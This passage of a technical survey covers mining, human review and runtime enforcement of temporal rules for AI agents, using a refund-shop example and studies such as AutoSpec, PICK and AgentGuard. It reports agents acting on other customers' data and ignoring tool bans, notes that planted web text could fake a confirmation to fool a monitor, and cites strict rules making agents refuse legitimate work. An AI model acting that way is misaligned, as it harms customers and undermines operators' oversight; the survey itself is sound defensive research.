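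A mined rule may be intended even if no document states it. The DeepSeek agents broke 89 rules, 45 of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. The Qwen agents broke 121, of which 44 were unwritten. AgentPex would have left out these unwritten rules. Nearly all the cases in which an agent acted on another customer's data broke one of them, and it is hard to imagine an airline accepting such behavior. However, a language model proposed the unwritten rules and the researchers judged them, without confirmation from an airline.

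A reported match between a mined rule and the application's text still needs checking. *Agentic AI Process Observability* describes a small calculator application in which a manager agent is supposed to delegate arithmetic to a calculator agent. The researchers mined a branching rule from 290 runs on the same formula, in which either the calculator agent or the manager does the addition after the calculator agent divides. They then asked a language model to find this rule in the application's text.

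The model cited an instruction that division comes before addition and answered that the text implied the rule. That instruction covers the order of the operations but not who performs them. The manager's description, in the same text, forbids it to call tools, so the model's answer was right about the order but missed that the other half of the rule was a violation.

### Changing the model, the harness or the prompt

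The researchers then changed the calculator application to stop the manager from doing arithmetic. They first gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still called some. After they also rewrote the task and the manager's description in stricter terms, only the calculator agent used the tools. So the manager's behaviour had depended on the wording of the prompt, even though it had appeared in most of the 290 runs.

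The shop could do the same with its model. If a new model with the same prompt and tools stops sending emails, the emails were probably a habit of the old one. But the new model may instead be breaking a rule that the old one followed. The rule about turns holds more often with Qwen than with DeepSeek, but this difference alone doesn't show that the prompt requires it.

Agreement between models also doesn't show whether a rule is intended. Two models may both send emails because the prompt asks for them, because the harness offers an email tool right after each refund, or because both learned from similar descriptions of customer service. Changing one of these at a time can identify the cause. If the emails stop when the shop removes a sentence from the prompt, that sentence caused them. Somebody still has to know why the sentence was there, since it could be a requirement or an example included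 without much thought.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

Gabel and Su, in *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012), assume that a true rule is one a program needs to work correctly. To test whether A must come before B, their tool delays the call to A until B has finished, then runs the program's tests. If the tests still pass, the tool rejects the rule. It keeps the delay as short as possible so that little else changes. It also first checks that the tests use both calls, because otherwise every altered program would pass.

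They applied this to 7,848 rules mined from Java programs. One rule required a program to reset a compiler test before executing it. The program crashed without the reset, so the rule was real. Another rule put two file attributes in a fixed order, but the program worked equally well when the tool reversed them. In a third case, the altered program ran normally at first and failed only much later, because it had generated invalid code.

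The shop could run a similar experiment with simulated tools, where mistakes cost nothing. The harness could hold back the identity check, the confirmation or the email while the agent issues the refund. Suppose the test is whether the right amount reaches the right person:

| Change | Honest customer who wants the refund | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| No identity check before the refund | passes | an impostor asks: fails |
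| No confirmation before the refund | passes | the customer would prefer an exchange: passes |
| No email after the refund | passes | the customer expects a receipt: passes |

With honest customers, the experiment would reject both policy rules along with the email habit. To show that the identity check matters, the shop has to include an impostor in the test, so somebody has to think of that danger first. Even with an impostor, a run that skips the confirmation passes, because the test doesn't check what the customer wanted. Gabel and Su acknowledge the same limitation for programs, where incomplete tests can make a necessary rule appear unnecessary.

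They also describe the opposite mistake. Suppose a program always checks a list's size before reading from it. If every list in that program might be empty, each altered version fails. The check then appears necessary in general, although other programs may not need it. An experiment on the shop's agent would likewise cover only the situations in the sandbox.

If the tool can't find a way to break a rule, it classes the rule as unimportant, on the grounds that a programmer couldn't break it either. That makes sense when the rule holds only because one function calls another, but it would mislead the shop. If the shop's harness blocks every refund without an identity check because that rule matters so much, the tool will class the rule as unimportant.

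These experiments measure the consequences of leaving out a step, which don't always show whether the step was intended. A shop may require a step for legal reasons even if leaving it out has no effect that a test can detect. It may also have no opinion on a step that turns out to be useful.

### Planting a rule

A team can check its mining procedure by planting a rule it knows is intended. In simulated conversations, the shop could instruct its agent to write an internal note, N, before every refund, R, and then mine the runs as usual. If "no R before N" isn't among the mined rules, the alphabet may lack an event for notes, or the confidence threshold may be too high. Fahim and colleagues ran a similar test on runs generated from known formulas, and their method often failed to recover the original formula.

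The shop could plant a habit at the same time by having the harness make a pointless call, H, before every refund. N and H would then have the same support and confidence, so no miner that only counts events could identify which of them the shop wanted. The shop can use the pair to evaluate the steps that follow mining. If checking against documents or asking a human reviewer leads it to accept N and reject H, the shop has some reason to trust that step with rules whose origin it doesn't know.

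Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, used planting for a different purpose, to test a formula for how often a monitor still detects a pattern when some events go missing. Their recorded data couldn't test it properly because so many events could complete each pattern that losing a few made no difference. They planted patterns with only one to three suitable events for each step, and the formula was accurate to within 0.0025.

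They also planted a pattern in which the choice of one event limited the choice of the next, which broke one of the formula's assumptions. With half the events missing, the formula predicted detection in 28% of cases, but the pattern was detected in only 22%. Planted examples can reveal such weaknesses when somebody designs them to, but they are less informative if they are all cleaner and more frequent than real rules. For example, a miner that recovers a rule requiring a note before every refund may still miss a rule that applies only to refunds above €500.

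### Comparing the agent with chance

Some rules hold in every run because almost any behaviour would satisfy them. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, correct for this by comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour. A rule scores well if the demonstrations satisfy it much more often than random actions would. If q is the share of N demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and r is the probability that random actions do, the score for q > r is

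N · [q log₂(q/r) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − r))].

For the refund log, the random agent chooses five events in a row, each with equal probability from V, L, C, R and M. It has a 0.54 probability of satisfying "no R before V" and the same probability of satisfying "after R, eventually M". In the log, the first rule holds in seven of the eight runs (vacuously in run 5), and the second holds in all eight. The identity-check rule therefore scores 3.0 bits and the email rule 7.1 bits.

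A rule that a run must not consist entirely of refunds also holds in all eight runs, but a random agent satisfies it 99.97% of the time, so it scores less than 0.01 bits. Comparing rules with a random agent's behavior helps discard ones like this, which would rank as high as the email rule on confidence alone.

The score is higher for the email than for the identity check because it measures how far the agent's behaviour is from random, and the agent sends emails more reliably than it checks identities. The method also assumes that the demonstrator is trying to satisfy some rule. If that is true of the shop's agent, the score is evidence of the agent's goal, which may differ from what the shop wants.

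### Shuffled runs

Another comparison keeps the events of each run but puts them in random order. If a rule does equally well on the shuffled runs, its score doesn't depend on order. These are the average confidences over all possible orders for four rules in the refund log:

| Rule | Original runs | Shuffled runs | In the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is followed by M | 1.00 | 0.50 | no |
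| V before R | 0.86 | 0.43 | yes |
| V before C | 0.83 | 0.42 | no |
| V before L | 0.57 | 0.43 | no |

Each of the seven runs with a refund also contains one email, which comes after the refund in half of the possible orders. Six of the seven contain an identity check, so "V before R" holds in three of the seven shuffled runs on average.

The test gives the right result for V and L, since the policy leaves their order open and shuffling makes little difference to the rule. But the rule about the email drops the most, and "V before C" drops about as much as "V before R", even though the policy requires neither the email rule nor "V before C". The test detects any order the agent keeps to, including one it follows only out of habit.

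Shuffling the events in each run can also lower an intended rule's confidence only slightly. Suppose an agent sends ten messages in every run, and the shop requires at least one of them before the refund. If the agent always complies, the rule's confidence is 1.00. In a random order, at least one of the ten messages comes before the refund with probability 10/11, so shuffling lowers the confidence only to 0.91.

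Kekatos and colleagues found an extreme case of this in 757,932 internet packets from 21 receivers on four continents. Their rules have time windows. For example, a rule might require a packet of one kind within the four seconds before each packet of another kind. A rule's score, called coverage, is the share of packets of the second kind that have such a match. They shuffled the data by randomly reassigning the existing timestamps among the packets, without changing the packets' contents.

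One rule needed its time window, even though shuffling made no measurable difference to its coverage of about 99%. When all the conditions had to hold within a single packet, coverage fell by 78 points. Shuffling had no measurable effect because suitable packets were so common that nearly every window contained one, whatever the order.

For other rules, shuffling raised the score, in two cases by more than 80 points, because the suitable packets had been unevenly distributed and a random order spread them over more windows. Kekatos and colleagues use shuffling only to measure sensitivity to order, and they point out that mined rules don't support conclusions about cause and effect.

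### False matches from merged logs

The same packets show how easily combining logs can create a regularity. Each receiver's clock started at zero. When the researchers put all the recordings on one time axis without correcting for this, the coverage of one rule rose from 11.64% to 91.59%, although it was no higher than 22.00% at any single receiver. Patterns that began with a packet recorded on one continent were being completed by packets recorded on another. Once the researchers separated the recordings in time, coverage returned to 11.64%.

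The refund log would have the same problem if the shop merged its eight runs, started each at second zero and recorded one event per second. Every refund comes at the third or fourth event. By then, the merged log would already contain a V, an L and a C, and an identity check for one customer would count as a check for another. All three policy rules would therefore hold for every refund, and the violations in runs 4, 7 and 8 would disappear.

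To avoid this, the shop can check each run separately and add up the counts. If source i has sᵢ relevant events and coverage cᵢ, the overall coverage is

Σ sᵢcᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

Kekatos and colleagues prove that this equals the coverage of the merged data when no match can span two sources. The sources only need to exchange candidate rules and counts, so the raw logs can stay where they are. But the method doesn't work for a rule whose events are in different logs, such as an identity check by one agent and a refund by another.

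## How people review mined rules

Automatic tests can remove some candidate rules before anyone reads them, but people have to decide which of the remaining rules the shop wants. Their decisions are only useful if they can understand a rule and notice when it is wrong.

### From a candidate to a decision

A review could proceed as follows:

1. A program ranks the candidates and groups those that concern the same event.
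2. For each candidate, the program shows the reviewer a run that satisfies the rule and a run that breaks it.
3. The reviewer accepts, edits, rejects or postpones the rule.
4. The reviewer records the reason.

Confidence is a poor basis for the ranking, because in the refund log it would put the email habit ahead of all three policy rules. The shop could instead start with the events that do the most damage when they go wrong, such as refunds. If the program groups all the candidate rules about what comes before R, the reviewer can consider the conditions for a refund together. The group should include rules that follow from other rules, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects "V before C" might never see "V before R".

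The program also has to choose its example runs with some care. Run 1 satisfies ¬R W C, and run 4 breaks it. Run 5 satisfies it only vacuously, so it would be of little use to the reviewer. No run in the log breaks the email rule, so the program has to construct one, such as V L C R, which is run 1 without the email. If the reviewer finds that run acceptable, the email isn't a requirement.

An ordinary program can find the example runs by evaluating the formula on every run, and is better suited to this than a language model. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that language models judged temporal rules less accurately as the events got further apart and as the number of rules grew. They recommend using the model only to recognise events and using logic to check their order.

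For the refund log, the reviewer's decisions might look like this:

| Candidate | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| C before R | accept | the policy requires it, and run 4 is a violation |
| V before R | edit to "V or a login before R" | customers who have logged in have already shown who they are |
| after R, eventually M | reject | the email is optional |
| after C, eventually R | postpone | nobody has decided what happens if a customer confirms and then cancels |

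Without the recorded reasons, the miner would propose the email rule again next month, and a new reviewer wouldn't know whether somebody had rejected it as unwanted or just found too little evidence for it.

### How long a review takes

Suppose an agent has 20 tools, and the miner uses five templates with two blanks each. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different tools, so the five templates produce 1,900 candidate rules. At 30 seconds per candidate, one person would need almost 16 hours to review them all.

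Reviewing takes longer for larger systems. At 30 seconds per rule, the 7,611 rules that Perracotta mined from Windows would have taken 63 hours to review, while the 142 left after filtering would have taken 71 minutes. Filtering therefore saves far more time than reading faster, but if a filter removes an intended rule, reviewers never see it.

Thirty seconds is also optimistic if the reviewer has to read whole runs. Annotators for AgentRx needed at least 20 minutes for each failed run. A reviewer can only reach thirty seconds if the program reduces each example to the few events that matter for the rule.

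### Judging rules about programs

In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) tested how well people judge mined rules about ordinary programs. They used Daikon, a tool that observes a program's executions and reports invariants, which are conditions that held every time. For example, Daikon may report that a method never returns a negative number. Its invariants mostly concern values, not the order of events, but like mined temporal rules, they may fail in the next execution even if they held in every observed one.

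The researchers generated invariants for each of three small Java classes from 1,000 random tests. They then looked for counterexamples to every invariant, both by hand and by running many more tests, and counted an invariant as correct if they found none. They counted 65% to 83% of the invariants as correct, depending on the class and the version of the study.

Thirty students (11 graduate and 19 undergraduate) at two Korean universities completed the task. Each spent 20 to 25 minutes studying the code of one class and writing five invariants for it, then classified between 84 and 127 generated invariants on paper. The time limit allowed 24 to 42 seconds per invariant, close to the speed assumed above for the shop.

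On average, the students misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. An earlier study had concluded that people could easily remove incorrect invariants, but its participants had a program-checking tool.

These error rates would be a serious problem for the shop. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 candidates, of which 10 are intended rules and 90 are habits. The reviewer would accept 7 to 9 of the intended rules and 23 to 53 of the habits, so most of the accepted rules would be habits.

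The students' task was easier than the shop's in one respect. Staats and colleagues told them to assume the program was correct, so they only had to compare each invariant with what the code does. The researchers also left out invariants about the inputs a method expects, because a tester can't know what the programmer intended there. A reviewer at the shop has to judge that kind of intention, and has no source code that determines what the agent will do.

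The researchers mostly failed to explain the errors. Neither the students' grades and experience nor the length of an invariant predicted the errors well, and the larger classes were not clearly harder than the small one. But the invariants that almost everyone misjudged all matched what people expect a program to do and failed only in unusual cases.

In one example, a method returns the top item of a stack, or `null` if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that the method returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty. This is plausible but wrong, because a program can also put `null` on the stack as an item. The candidate "after C, eventually R" could mislead the shop's reviewer in the same way. A refund normally follows a confirmation, and does in all six runs that contain a confirmation, but the rule would forbid the agent to stop when a customer confirms and then cancels.

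### Reading and writing temporal logic

A reviewer may also misunderstand the formula itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying this after they attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They collected answers in four rounds over two years:

| Round | Participants | Method |
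|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 students in a logic course | quizzes, partly written by the students |
| 2 | 57 students in the next year's course | survey |
| 3 | 29 researchers who had used LTL before | shorter survey |
| 4 | 11 students | interviews in which they reasoned aloud |

The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also judged whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found errors in all three tasks, among researchers as well as students. Participants made the most errors when writing formulas.

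One common misconception is that a formula applies to the whole run even without the operator G. A reviewer who wants to forbid refunds might write ¬R instead of G ¬R. But ¬R only concerns the first event, so it is true of all eight runs in the refund log, even though seven of them contain a refund. Another misconception is that φ U ψ requires φ to become false as soon as ψ is true. A reviewer who believes this could read ¬R W C as requiring the agent to pay the refund at the moment the customer confirms.

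Given these results, "edit" is the riskiest of the reviewer's four options, because editing a formula means writing one. A safer tool would let the reviewer change the events in a template or describe the change in words, then show which logged runs get a different result under the new rule.

Translating formulas into English may not be enough for reviewers who only need to read them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had 62 people judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can include numbers and time limits. Participants had to decide whether a specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win the game for the blue team, whether some plan satisfying it could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

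After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications was valid and received a small payment for every correct answer. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

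The format made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with them. Participants' confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In a review of mined rules, it would lead people to accept rules that only describe the agent's habits. The shop could try to counter it by first showing reviewers the run that breaks the rule and by requiring a reason for every acceptance, though none of these studies tested either measure.

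The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols, many more than ¬R W V, so reviewers may do better with simple precedence rules. However, length made no significant difference within that range. Siu and colleagues also cite experiments in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z tended to reason from what they knew about the familiar things a specification mentioned, and not from its logic. Names such as "verify identity" and "refund" could lead reviewers to do the same, even with simple rules.

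Researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that people understand such formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable, but none of the research teams had asked anyone outside the team to interpret the results.

### What AutoSpec's practitioners rated

AutoSpec revises experts' safety rules using labelled runs. It is one of the few systems for agents whose rules practitioners have rated. Ma and colleagues recruited ten people with more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems. Each person looked at four scenarios, two with code and two with household robots. Each scenario included a run, its correct label, and explanations of the decision from AutoSpec's rules and from a language model that classified runs.

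The participants rated both methods from 1 to 5:

| Quality | AutoSpec's rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| How easy it is to understand the decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy it is to change the method | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust in using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants rated AutoSpec higher in 101 of the 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. Judging by their written comments, they preferred AutoSpec because they could see which condition had triggered a rule and propose an exact change, whereas they doubted that changing the language model's prompt would have only the intended effect.

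This is good evidence that practitioners prefer explicit rules, but it doesn't show that they can find a wrong one. The participants already knew the correct label, and nobody asked them to identify a faulty rule. An exception for package managers, for example, would have looked just as clear and easy to edit if it had let malicious software through. High trust ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

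A test of detection would hide the labels and count how many planted rules and planted habits the participants accept.

### Judging runs instead of formulas

People can also judge examples while a program works out which formula fits their answers. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this called PICK, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. The user describes a requirement in words, and a language model or another source provides several candidate formulas. PICK then finds examples on which the candidates differ and shows them in pairs. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it as unsure.

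PICK drops a candidate only after two answers count against it. In early trials, it dropped candidates after one such answer, and many participants eliminated every candidate. A candidate also needs some accepted examples in its favour, so it can't win merely because the user has rejected everything else.

The researchers tested PICK with paid online participants, 50 in each condition. For comparison, one group chose directly from a list of candidates without seeing examples. The first two tests used regular expressions, which describe patterns of text, and access policies, which determine who may do what with a document:

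| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of two letters | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

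People who judged examples did better on every problem than those who read the list, although the differences for variable names and server access were too small to rule out chance. The problem about dates is especially relevant to mined rules because all its candidates were wrong, which may also happen when rules are mined. Only 26% of the people who read the list recognised that none was correct, compared with about two thirds of those who judged examples.

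Prasad and colleagues tested temporal logic with three requirements about coloured lights, such as "red is on in exactly one state". Novices who judged sequences reached the correct formula in 56% of cases, compared with 43% and 44% for people trained in LTL in two earlier studies. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because their answers were used only to choose among formulas that included a correct one, while the trained people had to write formulas themselves. Most of the novices' advantage came from one requirement, and the differences on the other two were not statistically significant.

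The novices got 44% of the cases wrong even though they had examples and a written requirement to compare each one with. The shop's reviewer won't have a written requirement when judging an unwritten rule.

### Grouping runs

Judging hundreds of runs still takes a lot of time. *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* (Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues, 2003) reduced the work by using concept analysis to group similar runs. Each group consists of all the runs that share some set of features, together with every feature they have in common.

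Suppose the features of the refund log are the events V, L, C and R. Runs 1, 2, 3 and 6 contain all four events and form one group, which the reviewer could label good with a single decision. A larger group, whose runs share only C and R, also includes runs 7 and 8. The reviewer would see that it mixes good and bad runs and move on to smaller groups.

Ammons and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called Cable and used it on specifications from their own miner. They report that debugging with Cable took on average less than a third as many decisions as inspecting every run. In one case it took 28 decisions instead of 224.

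These figures count decisions, not mistakes. A mistake about a group affects every run in it, so the choice of features matters. The run C R V L M, in which the agent pays before it checks anything, also contains V, L, C and R, so the features above would group it with the four good runs. A reviewer who looked at only one run from the group could then approve it along with them. Adding features for order, such as "V before R", would keep it separate.

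### Asking about one run that separates two rules

A program can also choose the most useful run to ask about. Two formulas that separate the good runs in the refund log from the bad ones are F V ∧ F L and (¬R W V) ∧ (¬R W L). No run in the log can decide between the two, but the new run R V L M can:

- It satisfies F V ∧ F L, because both checks occur.
- It breaks (¬R W V) ∧ (¬R W L), because the refund comes before them.

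If the reviewer accepts the run, the program discards the formula about order. If the reviewer rejects it, the program discards F V ∧ F L. It also discards X ¬C, the smallest formula for the log, because the run's second event is V, not C.

The reviewer should reject R V L M, but perhaps because the customer never confirms, not because the checks come late. It would be better to ask about the run C R V L M, which separates the same two formulas and has late checks as its only fault.

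Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turned this idea into a complete method. Their program starts with some labelled runs and lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit them. It takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis, picks a rival and searches for a run that satisfies only one of the two. The teacher, in the reviewer's role, labels that run, and the program removes every formula that contradicts the label. If no run can distinguish the two formulas, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking the teacher. It stops when no distinguishable rival remains.

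Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 known formulas, with five repetitions each. Twenty of the formulas allowed any sequence of events. The other 16 came from simulated environments, such as a taxi that has to pick up a passenger before delivering anyone, and there the program asked only about possible sequences. It found a formula equivalent to the correct one every time:

| Setting | Average number of labelled runs | Of these, beyond the initial 10 |
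|---|---|---|
| Any sequence | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| Simulated environments | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The number of labelled runs grew slowly with formula size. In the first setting, it rose from 10.6 for the smallest formulas to 20.9 for the largest, and the program sometimes had to consider 5.1 million candidates.

Choosing runs deliberately was much more effective than checking random ones. In the simulated environments, a version of the program that compared only three rival formulas at a time often stopped too early. When Roy and Huang tested each of its answers on sixty random runs, they caught only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. A reviewer who approves a rule after looking at a random sample of runs may likewise miss the rare situation in which it fails.

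The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the correct formula and never made a mistake. Roy and Huang leave a study with people and unreliable answers to future work. In their method, a single wrong answer permanently removes the correct formula. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of answering 16 questions without an error is 44%. PICK's rule of dropping a candidate only after two contrary answers would help.

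Wrong labels in the original log cause the same problem. The reviewer's judgment of V L R M would help decide whether a refund needs a confirmation. But V L R M is run 4, which is already labeled good in the log, so the program would exclude the confirmation rule from the start and never ask the reviewer about that run. The shop should therefore let the reviewer check the initial labels too, especially those that come from an automatic score.

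The program can also prompt the reviewer to explain what is wrong with a run, for instance whether something is missing or in the wrong order. When the program used these answers to narrow the search, correct ones reduced the number of labelled runs it needed by up to 16%, but with incorrect ones it found the right formula in only 54% to 74% of cases. Incorrect answers did not cause this harm when the program used them only to decide which competing formulas to compare first, so that is the safer way to use a reviewer's explanations.

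The method is practical only for small formulas. The tests used at most three kinds of event, and when Roy and Huang allowed formulas of size 9, one run generated 31.4 million candidates and needed 3.4 gigabytes of memory. With their operators, ¬R W C has size 6, but the shop's full policy has size 14 even in a compact form, so the shop would have to settle one rule at a time.

### Checking what else a rule matches

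A reviewer usually has a particular run in mind when proposing or editing a rule, and can easily overlook the rule's effect on others. Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, address this in a system for correcting agents that process invoices. An expert describes a mistake in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a rule. Before the expert can approve the rule, a program makes three checks:

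1. The rule must have a valid form.
2. It must match the case that the expert complained about. If it doesn't, the model broadens it.
3. The program applies it to a sample of other cases and lists any further matches. If there are unintended ones, the model narrows the rule, for example to one supplier or a range of amounts.

The system repeats this up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the expert sees a warning. Ordinary code enforces the checks, so the language model can't skip them.

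The shop could use the same procedure for run 4. Suppose a reviewer sees the missing confirmation and proposes F C, "every run contains a confirmation". Run 4 breaks this rule, as intended, but so does run 5, in which the customer only asked a question. The reviewer can then replace F C with ¬R W C, which only run 4 breaks.

However, narrowing a rule automatically can hide real violations. Suppose a customer complains about a refund that nobody confirmed, and the reviewer proposes ¬R W C in response. The program would report that run 4 also breaks the rule. Because run 4 is labeled "good", the model might classify this match as unintended and restrict the rule to the customer who complained, even though run 4 is a violation. The shop should therefore show such matches to the reviewer before changing the rule.

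For each approved rule, Agent Gym records who approved it and when, which cases it was meant for, and which part of the written business rules it relates to. Experts can approve corrections to individual kinds of case, but several people must agree to permanent changes to the business rules or the agent itself. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues also suggest that a manager give a second approval for some corrections.

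They have implemented the system only for invoices and report no user study, so it is unclear how often experts notice a bad match. The rules are conditions on the fields of a case, such as the supplier's name, not on the order of events. The list of matches would work just as well for temporal rules, since a program can evaluate a formula on every stored run. Checking the whole log instead of a sample would also reveal rare matches.

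### Who should review

Different people at the shop have different parts of the knowledge that a review needs:

| Reviewer | Can know | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tool developer | what each call does and which orders the harness forces | why the shop wants a step |
| Policy owner | what the shop requires, why, and with which exceptions | what an event in the log stands for, or what a formula means |
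| Auditor | what laws and industry standards require | the shop's unwritten intentions and the inner workings of the agent |

The rule "L before R" shows why one reviewer may not be enough. The developer might reject it as unnecessary because the refund tool needs an amount that only the order lookup returns. The policy owner would accept it because the shop wants the agent to look at the order before paying. If the shop dropped the rule and later bought a refund tool that doesn't need the amount, no rule would require the lookup.

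For the email rule, the developer can confirm that the model sends the email without the harness forcing it to. The policy owner can add that the shop never asked for the email. An auditor might still object if local law requires a written receipt for refunds. Any of them could make the wrong decision alone, even if they are right about the part they know.

The policy owner should make the final decision about what the shop requires, since the business has to answer for what its agent does. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. Before the policy owner decides, the developer should confirm that the events and the formula mean what the policy owner thinks they mean.

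Auditors have a harder task because they often see only an agent's inputs and outputs. Alamdari and colleagues provide methods that let outside evaluators check logs under these conditions, but only against rules that somebody has already stated. They also cite research that found audits rarely involve the people a system has harmed. The shop's customers could tell a reviewer what the log may not contain, such as whether they would have preferred an exchange to the refund that the agent paid without asking.

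## Enforcing accepted rules and keeping them current

Once the policy owner has accepted a rule, the harness can check it while the agent is working. The miner evaluated the rule on finished runs, but during a run the harness has only the events so far, which may not be enough to tell whether the run will satisfy the rule.

### Checking a rule before the run ends

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, distinguish four states that a rule can be in after each event:

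- Permanently satisfied: no later event can break the rule.
- Temporarily satisfied: the run satisfies the rule so far, but a later event could break it.
- Temporarily violated: the run would break the rule if it ended now, but a later event could still repair this.
- Permanently violated: no later event can repair the violation.

Take run 4 of the refund log, V L R M, and suppose that the shop's accountants do need an email after every refund:

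| After | ¬R W V | ¬R W C | G(R → F M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| L | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| R | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily violated |
| M | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied |

The harness can enforce ¬R W C by checking each refund call before it runs. When the agent proposes a refund, the harness adds R to the events so far, evaluates the rule, and refuses the call if the result is a permanent violation. For a precedence rule like this one, it only has to record whether C has occurred. Several existing engines take temporal rules as input and check calls before executing them, including those described by Elkoussy and Perez, by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for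 LLM Agents*, and by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) in *LeanGuard*. The shop could translate its accepted rules for one of these engines.

The email rule is different because no single call breaks it. The email could still be sent later, so a violation is certain only when the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules after the run finishes. The harness could also remind the agent when it tries to finish without sending the email, but this doesn't help if the program crashes first. If the rule sets a deadline, such as an email within three events of the refund, it can be broken during the run, and the harness can count down to the deadline.

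Monitoring can continue after a permanent violation. De Giacomo and colleagues also define compensation rules, which apply only after a run has broken another rule. If a refund goes out without a confirmation, the shop could require a report to a supervisor before the run ends.

All these checks depend on the recorded history. If text on a web page can make the harness record a confirmation, a refund that nobody confirmed will pass the check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats a trustworthy record of where events came from as a prerequisite for enforcing rules about history.

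### Logging, warning, asking and blocking

The harness can respond to a violation in several ways, and the stronger responses need better evidence for the rule:

| Response | What happens to the call | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log | the harness executes it and records the violation | somebody thinks the rule may be intended |
| Warn | the agent sees the rule and may change or repeat the call | the policy owner has accepted the rule, but its exceptions are unclear |
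| Ask | the call waits for a person | the policy owner has accepted the rule, violations are rare and costly, and a person can see what the log lacks |
| Block | the harness refuses it | the policy owner allows no further exceptions, and a trial showed few false alarms |

High confidence alone justifies only logging a rule's violations, since even the email habit has confidence 1.00. Asking a person to approve a call works only if such calls are rare, because people who see many prompts approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones.

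Even a rule the shop certainly intends may be unsuitable for blocking if the events it depends on are detected unreliably. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 10 of them without a confirmation, and the program that detects confirmations in the chat misses 5% of those that customers gave. The harness would block the 10 unconfirmed refunds and about 50 confirmed ones. A warning would do less damage, because the agent could ask the customer again.

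Strict rules can also prevent most of an agent's useful work. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared five sets of rules in 225 controlled runs. The most permissive set prevented no violations and the strictest prevented 68%, but task success fell from 36% to 7%. AgentGuard's rules were only text in the prompt, but they still led agents to refuse legitimate work.

How the harness refuses a call also affects compliance and task completion. Elkoussy and Perez tested a setting that blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This raised average compliance for five of seven models. Another setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three of the seven models then complied less than they did without enforcement. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compliance was 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and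 0.53 with forced endings. The tools in this test only did arithmetic, so the figures may differ for real work. Sankar and colleagues found that four of five models completed more customer-service tasks when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint than when it gave no explanation.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking an action in the middle of a procedure can itself do harm. If the agent cancels an order and the harness then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The shop should check the conditions for a refund before the agent cancels the order.

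A new rule can start at the weakest level of enforcement, where violations are logged but not blocked. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which a gateway outside the agent's code checks every tool call against a set of policies. Customers can mark each policy as active or log-only. The gateway evaluates both kinds on the same calls but enforces only the active ones. A single active prohibition blocks a call even if other policies permit it, so one wrong active rule can block legitimate work.

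*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system that keeps agents within their assigned tasks, adds a limited rollout between logging and full enforcement. A new policy has to pass tests and a human review, then run on a sample of live traffic without affecting it, before it can block calls in the rollout. The operators keep the previous version unchanged so they can return to it if the new one causes problems.

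### ProbGuard: intervening before the violation

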